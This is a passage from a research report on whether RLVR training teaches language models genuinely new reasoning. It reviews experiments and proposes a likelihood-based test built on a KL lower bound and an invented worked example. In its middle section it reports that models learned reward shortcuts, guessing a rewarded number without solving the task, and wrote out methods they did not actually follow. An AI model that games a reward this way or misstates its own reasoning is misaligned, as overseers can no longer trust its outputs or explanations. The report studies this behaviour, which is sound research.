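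This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' results. A rare correct answer to one of the hardest problems may be right by chance, but GRPO reinforces it anyway. On one geometry problem, the model wrote only the answer, 40, and got the full reward. Chen and colleagues also measured success within 256 attempts, whereas the loss here is in ordinary accuracy.

Rewriting the problems made them more useful for training. Each rewrite stated the original answer, hid one of the numbers in the question and asked the model to find that number. Training on the rewritten problems raised accuracy on Minerva to 26.5%, slightly above the result from training on all the data. The rewrites kept the mathematical relation in each problem, so this fits the view that the difficulty was sampling a first correct answer, which the model managed when the question was closer to what it could already do.

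### Adding a few solutions from a teacher

A stronger model can also supply correct solutions that the model being trained rarely or never finds. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained five models in three rounds. In each round they sampled the model 256 times on every training problem, chose 20 to 43 problems that it rarely or never solved, and fine-tuned it on a teacher model's worked solutions to those problems. They then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. At least three of the five starting models were already instruction-tuned or distilled.

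The tests used AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. The five starting models had 538 unsolved problems between them after 256 attempts, and training made 226 of these solvable. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas plain RLVR on the same models lowered it by 0.5 points.

The gain came from the teacher's solutions and RL together, and we can't tell how much RL contributed because Cai and colleagues don't report results for a model that received the solutions without RL. They also don't report new samples from the untrained models on the test problems.

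If nothing had changed, about as many of the roughly 1,950 training problems would have moved into the unsolved group by chance as moved out of it.

| Starting model | Problems that left the unsolved group | Problems that joined it | Teacher solutions to unsolved problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77 | 9 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21 | 11 | 40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44 | 4 | 60 |

Luck can't explain the results in the first and third rows, though it might explain those in the second. But the teacher had shown each model the solutions to dozens of unsolved problems, and many of the problems that became solvable may be among these. This explanation doesn't apply to the test problems.

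Another weakness of the test results is that the starting models scored implausibly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved none of the AIME 2024 problems in one attempt and only 16.7% of them in 256 attempts, although DeepSeek reported 86% accuracy on the same competition when it released the model. Qwen2.5-7B scored 17.7% on MATH500, about half of what Yue and colleagues measured. Responses that hit a length limit, or answers that the checker missed, would explain such scores. Training could then make a problem "solvable" by teaching the model to finish sooner or to put its answer in a box, as the teacher's solutions did.

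The counts are also inconsistent. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the pass@256 scores imply 53 unsolved test problems, but the problem-by-problem count starts with 86 unsolved. That model accounts for 53 of the 226 newly solvable problems.

### Tasks made of known skills

Nobody can list what a model learned in pretraining that might help it on a mathematics benchmark. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* by inventing functions with meaningless names that transform strings of letters. For example, if func_16 reverses a string and func_4 doubles each letter, then func_4(func_16("ab")) is "bbaa". They first taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the individual functions through supervised training, then hid the definitions and used RL on problems that apply one function to the result of another.

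The trained model could solve problems with longer chains of functions than any it was trained on. RL on single functions and supervised training on correct answers to the two-function problems both gave almost no success on the longer chains. Practice with chains also helped on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, as long as the model could already do the individual steps.

Practice on single functions wasn't enough, so more reliable single steps can't fully explain the improvement. The model also had to learn to pass the result of one function to the next. Whether this counts as a new skill depends on how we define "new". Llama had surely seen nested functions in ordinary program code, so RL may have extended an old skill to unfamiliar functions. But the model could apply that skill to these functions only after RL.

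DELTA, a set of synthetic programming tasks from Sun and colleagues (2025), tests whether RL can teach a procedure when the starting model has no success at all. One family of tasks is based on the puzzle game Manufactoria and written in a notation created for the benchmark. Rewarding only programs that passed every test gave training nothing to reinforce, so Sun and colleagues first gave partial credit for each test passed and later switched to the stricter reward. Rewards stayed near zero for a long time, then rose abruptly until the model solved nearly all the problems in the family.

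This experiment differs from ordinary RLVR because it gave partial credit. The starting model never wrote a complete solution, but it could write programs that passed some of the tests, and training could build on those. The result is strong evidence that RL can reach complete solutions that the starting model would almost never have sampled, provided the reward gives credit for partial progress. ProRL also gave partial credit on its puzzles and programming tasks, which may be one reason its gains there held up better than those in mathematics.

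In DELTA, the new skill transferred well to variations within a problem family and to some new combinations of skills, but the trained models remained weak on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

### Rewards that a shortcut can satisfy

Alam and Rastogi (2025) also used synthetic tasks in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, but reached a more negative conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on two problems that each have exactly one best solution, and tested it on instances of different lengths with 256 attempts each.

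One task is to find the longest increasing subsequence of a list. For the numbers 797, 476, 335, 452 and 606, it is 335, 452, 606, which has length 3. The other is to fit as many activities as possible into a schedule without overlaps. The standard method sorts the activities by when they end and takes each one that doesn't clash with those already chosen. In both tasks the model must report the selected items and their number.

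Alam and Rastogi first rewarded only the number. On the subsequence task, the model soon stopped writing out its reasoning and just gave an answer. It had learned to estimate the subsequence's length without finding the subsequence. Its most common answer for the length was correct more often than before, but it was worse than the starting model at identifying the subsequence itself.

To find the rule behind these estimates, they predicted the model's answers from simple properties of the list, such as its length and how often it rises. The predictions explained 74% of the variation in the trained model's answers and none in the starting model's. They read this as a sign of shortcuts, but a model that had learned to solve the task properly would be just as predictable, because the properties include approximate solutions. A model they rewarded for the exact sequence was slightly more predictable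 (78%), although it was much better at finding sequences. The first model's missing reasoning and poor sequences are better evidence of a shortcut.

The scheduling task turned out differently. The starting model got the number right at least once for nearly every problem, as expected when the answer is a whole number no larger than 16. But it gave the exact schedule within 256 attempts for only 14% of the problems. After RL this rose to 64%, a gain of about 230 of the 462 test problems. Alam and Rastogi didn't sample the starting model again, but luck could not produce a difference that large.

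This is one of the largest coverage gains in these experiments. Part of the gain may come from better instruction following, because a response that lists the right activities in the wrong order counts as wrong. The improvement still shows that rewarding a number that a model could guess can also improve the solution behind that number.

When Alam and Rastogi rewarded a model for exact schedules, its most common answer was right for about 72% of the problems. Most responses began by sorting the activities, but only about 2% of these sorted lists were correct, so the model was evidently not carrying out the method it wrote down. This matters for the dispute about reasoning paths because repeated sampling and perplexity only assess the text of a response, which can differ from the calculation that produced a correct answer.

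Rewarding the exact sequence also changed the result on the subsequence task, with the share of problems for which the model's most common sequence was correct rising from about 8% to 42%. The shortcut therefore arose because the reward was for a number that the model could estimate, not because RL was generally unable to improve performance on the task.

### Features that emerge during training

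If text is an incomplete guide, researchers can examine the model's internal state, which at each token is a list of thousands of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe each state as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers name features after the text that activates them, such as words that introduce a conclusion.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* trained such a dictionary on the final RL model and used it to follow features through other training runs. A feature counted as emerging in a run if its link with reasoning words, such as those marking doubt or reflection, rose strongly in that run but not in the runs on other difficulty levels. Training on easy problems produced 5 such features, medium problems 4 and hard problems 35. The paper concludes that hard problems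 can induce "qualitatively new reasoning-associated features".

This definition requires a feature to become more closely tied to reasoning words, but not to be absent at the start. The model trained on the hardest group had the most emerging features and the worst benchmark results. Many of the features this training strengthened were for surface patterns, such as linking words, letters that label points in geometry, and mathematical typesetting. A count of emerging features is therefore a poor measure of new ability.

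Other studies suggest that RL mostly adjusts features that already exist. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) built a shared dictionary of features for a base model and two versions of it, one trained by imitation and one with RL. Imitation produced many features specific to the trained model, but RL produced far fewer. Du and colleagues found that RL strengthened features for formatting and weakened those for content. The suppressed features included some that fire when a response breaks down into broken characters, stray computer code or endless blank lines.

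These findings conflict less than they seem to, because RL can strengthen a feature that both models share. The features identified also depend on the autoencoder used. When Du and colleagues trained several kinds of autoencoder on the same internal states, the features that RL had strengthened most matched only moderately between the sparse autoencoders, with a similarity of 0.30, compared with 0.05 for random directions.

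Researchers can also easily mistake what a feature measures. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) trained an autoencoder on correct responses to look for features of good reasoning. The features separated good responses from bad ones, but mainly by whether the response contained a complete answer. A word count also separated them fairly well.

A new skill doesn't need a new feature, since a model could learn to chain two functions using only features it already had. To link a feature to a new ability, researchers would have to show that the feature is inactive in the base model on the same text, and that switching it off in the RL model makes the newly solved problems unsolvable again. It would be stronger evidence if switching the feature on in the base model let that model solve those problems.

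### Where the results conflict

The experiments differ in what the model started with and in what help it got:

| Experiment | Starting model | What training used besides a check of the final answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProRL | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Partial credit on some tasks |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Nothing |
| Cai and colleagues | Five models, most already post-trained | 60 to 103 teacher solutions per model |
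| Yuan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Earlier lessons in the single functions |
| DELTA | A small Qwen3 model | Partial credit at the start |
| Alam and Rastogi | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hints in half of the problems |

Long training expanded coverage in ProRL but reduced it in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Chen and colleagues trained on the same 7,500 problems 20 times, with no KL penalty, while ProRL used a much larger and more varied set. Repetition could explain the difference, although neither experiment tested this.

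The synthetic experiments differ mainly in how strongly a correct answer shows that the model worked through the problem. A model can hardly guess the output of a chain of string functions, but it can guess a number below 17. RL reinforced whatever produced the reward, which was working through the full chain in the string task and estimating the answer in the number task.

The evidence on plain RLVR in competition mathematics still conflicts. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, it raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%. The average change of −0.5 points does not reflect either result. The starting scores are too doubtful to treat the gain as a clear counterexample to Yue and colleagues, but the results suggest that the effect on coverage depends heavily on the model.

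Studies also differ in what they count as "new". Chen and colleagues, like Cai and colleagues, call a problem newly solvable if the starting model failed all 256 attempts at it. That is a much weaker condition than failing 1,024 attempts, so the starting model may already have been able to solve many of these problems.

Synthetic tasks can put a much tighter limit on the starting model's success rate, because failures on similar problems can be pooled. If 50 problems of the same kind each go unsolved in 128 attempts, there are 6,400 failures in total, and the average success rate is probably below 0.05%. Researchers also choose the kind of problem before they see the results, so they avoid selecting problems on which the starting model happened to be unlucky.

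## How to design a likelihood test that could find new reasoning

Researchers can learn more from a base model's probabilities than perplexity shows if they choose the responses carefully and measure how often the base model would take the same steps in any wording. The procedure proposed below combines controls from published studies with a lower bound on the base model's success probability. It is not an established test, and its sample sizes are rough choices.

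### Choosing the problems

The test could start by sampling the base model 1,024 times on each candidate problem and sorting the problems into those the model solves in more than 10% of attempts, those it solves less often and those it never solves. The easy problems show how RLVR changes solutions the base model already writes. New paths are most likely to turn up among the unsolved problems, but so are wrong answer keys and problems the base model missed by chance.

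A test can account for bad luck by sampling the base model another 1,024 times on every problem that only the RL model solved, and estimating the base model's success rate from the new batch only. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released RL models with their starting models, all of which already reasoned at length, and checked 144 cases in which only the RL model had solved a physics problem in eight attempts. Only five of these cases held up when checked. In one group of 121, the starting model solved 87 within 56 more attempts, and nine differed only in the form of the answer.

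The test should also include problems that only the base model solves, to gauge how many of the RL model's apparent gains could be due to chance.

Both models also need enough tokens to finish, because a base model that runs out may still be able to use the method. For limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, Yang attributes 82% of the change in single-attempt scores to how often the models finished in time.

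### Choosing the responses

A researcher would first collect at least 100 correct responses per problem from the RL model, checking their reasoning as well as their final answers, because wrong responses can't show whether a path to a correct solution is new. The base model would then score these responses alongside several comparison groups.

Comparing the two models' correct responses shows whether the RL model solves the problem differently when both succeed. The base model's wrong responses show how predictable any text about the problem is. If those wrong responses score the same as the RL model's correct ones, the score is weak evidence about correct reasoning.

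A stronger model's correct responses serve as a positive control. Some should use methods that the base model rarely or never uses. A test that can't distinguish these from the base model's own responses probably couldn't detect new reasoning in the RL model either. Other responses should use the base model's usual method. If those are just as unlikely under the base model, the test is detecting the stronger model's style. The stronger model shouldn't be one that the base model has learned to imitate.

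### Matching length, wording and settings

The test should compare responses of similar length, since later tokens tend to be easier to predict. To control for wording, another model can rewrite every response in the same plain format, but the researchers should check that the rewrites neither add nor remove steps. The rewrites are only for comparing perplexities and surprising tokens. The bound below requires the original responses, because a rewrite is not a sample from the RL model.

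Researchers should give both models the same prompt and calculate probabilities at the temperature they used for sampling. Temperature 1 without truncation is the simplest choice. *Sparse but Critical* points out that the KL divergence between truncated distributions may be undefined, because one model can give zero probability to a token that the other model uses.

### What to record besides perplexity

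For each response, record the total log-probability under both models. The difference between them is the log-ratio:

$$\ln \pi(y) - \ln \pi_0(y)$$

where $\pi$ is the RL model and $\pi_0$ the base model. Also list the tokens that the base model finds least likely and those with the largest log-ratios. A response that the base model wrote itself will contain some unlikely tokens by chance, but a large log-ratio means that training made the token much more probable.

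The test then divides the response into steps and adds up the log-ratios within each one. To allow for other wordings of an important step, it cuts the response off just before that step and has the base model continue it 1,000 times. The share of continuations that take the same step estimates how likely the base model is to take it from that point.

Yang's study includes a step-level comparison. A language model read 143 pairs of solutions, each with a correct one from the RL model and an incorrect one from its starting model, without knowing which model wrote which. The reader reported 80 steps found only in the RL solutions, but also 71 found only in the starting model's. A human check of a random sample confirmed only 10 of the 26 RL steps that received a clear verdict. On the physics problems, 49 of 60 supposedly new RL steps appeared in just four other samples from the starting model.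 A step comparison therefore needs a blind reader, a search for steps unique to either model, and many base samples.

### A lower bound on the base model's success

The log-ratios can guarantee that a base model is able to solve a problem. Let $s$ be the base model's success probability. Let $\pi^+$ be the distribution of the RL model's correct responses, which we get by sampling the RL model and discarding wrong answers, and let $\pi_0^+$ be the same for the base model. For any correct response, $\pi_0(y) = s\,\pi_0^+(y)$, so

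$$\text{KL}(\pi^+ \,\|\, \pi_0) = \text{KL}(\pi^+ \,\|\, \pi_0^+) + \ln\frac{1}{s}$$

The first term on the right is never negative. Writing $D$ for the divergence on the left, we get

$$\ln s \ge -D, \qquad \text{or} \qquad s \ge e^{-D}$$

*The Invisible Leash?* uses this identity in a proof about filtering. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) prove the inequality for probability densities in general in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. The use of the bound to test RL models is this report's own, as are the estimates and extensions that follow.

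Researchers can estimate $D$ from the RL model's correct responses. Discarding the wrong ones raises the probability of each correct response from $\pi(y)$ to $\pi(y)/s_{\text{RL}}$, where $s_{\text{RL}}$ is the RL model's success probability. Therefore

$$D = \text{average of } \big[\ln \pi(y) - \ln \pi_0(y)\big] \text{ over correct RL responses} + \ln\frac{1}{s_{\text{RL}}}$$

The last term is 0.7 nats if the RL model is right half the time and 2.3 nats if it is right 10% of the time. Leaving it out would overstate the guarantee.

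If $D$ is 5 nats, the base model solves the problem in at least 0.67% of attempts, so it has at least an 82% chance of solving it within 256 attempts. If $D$ is 6.9 nats, the guaranteed success rate is about one in 1,000, which is the standard for calling a path reachable with 1,024 attempts. At 60 nats, the guaranteed rate is about $10^{-26}$, too low to be useful.

$D$ can be large even if the base model solves the problem half the time, because the base model may word its solutions differently, which would make $\text{KL}(\pi^+ \,\|\, \pi_0^+)$ large. An average log-ratio of 0.06 nats per token adds up to 60 nats over 1,000 tokens. If the RL model always opens with a word that has a probability of 0.001 under the base model, that word alone adds 6.9 nats.

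The same bound applies to a single line of reasoning, such as the committee argument. If we keep only the RL responses that use this argument and replace $s_{\text{RL}}$ with their share of all RL responses, $e^{-D}$ is a lower bound on $P$, the base model's total probability of using the argument in any wording.

The bound holds for any procedure that produces correct responses, so token-swapping experiments could make it more useful. Suppose the base model writes most of a response and a fixed rule inserts a few of the RL model's top tokens. Only the inserted tokens contribute to the log-ratio. If half of these mixed responses are correct, and each correct one contains four inserted tokens that each have a probability of 0.2 under the base model, then $s$ is at least $0.5 \times 0.2^4$, or 0.08%. The base model would then have at least a 56% chance of solving the problem in 1,024 attempts.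 A useful bound would need far fewer insertions than the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which used about 250 per response.

### Importance-weighted estimates

Another method estimates $s$ itself from $N$ responses sampled from the RL model:

$$\hat{s} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\pi_0(y_i)}{\pi(y_i)} \times \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_i \text{ is correct} \\ 0 & \text{if not} \end{cases}$$

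If a correct response is 10,000 times as probable under the RL model as under the base model, it counts as one ten-thousandth of a success, to correct for how much more often the RL model writes it. Statisticians call this importance sampling. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes it for complete responses, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of probability ratio between a language model and a modified version of it.

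The estimate is correct on average but can be very unreliable for long responses, because each response's weight is the product of its token ratios. Suppose the log-ratios of 1,000 tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. The log-weight then has a standard deviation of 6.3 nats. If log-weights follow a normal distribution, half of the average weight comes from responses whose log-weight is at least 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, which occur about once in eight billion samples. An ordinary experiment would include none of these responses, so its estimate would be far too low.

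*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that an accurate estimate generally needs about $e^{K}$ samples, where $K$ is $\text{KL}(\pi_0^+ \,\|\, \pi)$. $K$ is large when the RL model rarely writes the base model's correct responses. Nguyen and colleagues found that the RL model's perplexity on those responses rose during training, which suggests that the estimate may need many samples.

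A batch of similar weights can also mislead, because the responses with the largest weights may be missing from it, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues warn. They therefore train their modified model to make the rare outcome more common without concentrating on a few ways of producing it. With GPT-2 and outcomes rarer than one in ten million, 95% of estimates using 128 samples each were within 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true probability, on average. RLVR doesn't train a model for this purpose, so we can't expect the same accuracy from an RL model.

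Even a poor estimate can provide a lower bound. Since $\hat{s}$ is never negative and has mean $s$, it exceeds $20s$ in at most 5% of experiments. We can therefore be 95% confident that $s$ is at least $\hat{s}/20$.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, without using a second one. They repeatedly shift sampling towards partial responses that seem more likely to reach the rare outcome. They tested the method on safety-related tasks. For mathematics, it would need some signal of which unfinished solutions are promising.

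### An invented example from start to finish

A model can compute the sum of squared binomial coefficients from the earlier example either by adding eleven squares or by using the committee argument. The measurements below are invented.

The base model gets the right answer in 341 of 1,024 attempts, always by adding squares. Of the RL model's 1,000 attempts, 600 use the committee argument correctly, 200 add the squares correctly and 200 fail. Both models would count as solving the problem, so we have to test for the committee argument separately.

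The base model scores all the responses:

| Responses | Average length in tokens | Total log-probability | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RL model, committee argument | 500 | −91.5 | 1.20 |
| Base model, correct | 450 | −90 | 1.22 |
| Base model, wrong | 450 | −108 | 1.27 |
| Stronger model, committee argument | 500 | −200 | 1.49 |
| Stronger model, adding squares | 500 | −193 | 1.47 |

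The RL model's committee responses have the lowest perplexity under the base model, so by the standard of Yue and colleagues they would count as within its distribution. The stronger model's responses have high perplexity whichever method they use, which suggests that the difference in perplexity is mostly due to style. Rewriting all the responses in one format brings their perplexities closer together, but the words that open the four steps of the committee argument remain unlikely in every rewrite.

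The original committee responses have an average log-probability of −60 under the RL model, so the average log-ratio is 31.5 nats. The four moves account for 17.9 nats of this, the RL model's usual opening word for 5.0, and small differences elsewhere for 8.6. Correcting for keeping only the 60% of responses that use the argument adds 0.5 nats, so $D$ is 32 nats. The guaranteed probability is about $10^{-14}$, which is too small to be useful.

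The importance-weighted estimate is $10^{-11}$, but a single response contributes a third of it, so the sample may be missing responses with even larger weights.

To measure the moves directly, the researchers cut RL responses off before each one and let the base model continue:

| Move | Base continuations that make it, out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| Look for something to count | 12 |
| Replace $\binom{10}{k}$ by $\binom{10}{10-k}$ | 8 |
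| Bring in a second group of ten | 9 |
| Count the committee as a whole | 11 |

Multiplying the four rates gives about $10^{-8}$, a thousand times the importance-weighted estimate. Even if every true rate were 2%, the base model would have about a 1 in 6,000 chance of completing the argument within 1,024 attempts. This is good evidence that RLVR made a previously unreachable path common, although the base model could already make each move about 1% of the time.

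The base model might reach the committee argument by a route that RL responses don't use, such as recalling a named identity, and 1,024 base samples are too few to rule that out. More base samples, or prompts that encourage other openings, would help to check for such a route.

If the counts had been 190, 220, 210 and 180, the conclusion would have been the opposite. The base model would have had about an 80% chance of finding the argument within 1,024 attempts, even with the same perplexities and $D$. The counts could be this high at the same perplexities if many different words can open each move.

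### Interpreting the outcomes

Under pure filtering, all correct responses to a problem should have the same log-ratio, $\ln(s_{\text{RL}}/s)$, and $D$ should equal $\ln(1/s)$. If the log-ratios differ widely among correct responses to the same problem, training has done more than filter.

| Outcome | What it favours |
| --- | --- |
| Correct RL responses to a problem all have nearly the same log-ratio, and $D$ is close to $\ln(1/s)$ | Filtering |
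| The RL model uses the base model's commonest methods more often, and its rarer correct methods less often | Sharpening beyond filtering |
| $D$ for a particular method is below about 7 nats | A path the base model could already reach |
| The base model's samples lack a method, and its continuations rarely make the important moves in any wording | A new path, in the sense that the base model couldn't reach it in practice |
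| $D$ is large, but the difference is spread thinly over many tokens | Ambiguous: this could be style or reasoning |
| The base model never solves the problem, but its continuations often make each move | Ambiguous until researchers multiply the rates for all the moves |
| The stronger model's unfamiliar methods score the same as the base model's own | No conclusion, because the test failed its positive control |

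Researchers need to multiply the rates because the base model can still be very unlikely to produce a solution made of many familiar steps, as in the earlier example with twenty steps.
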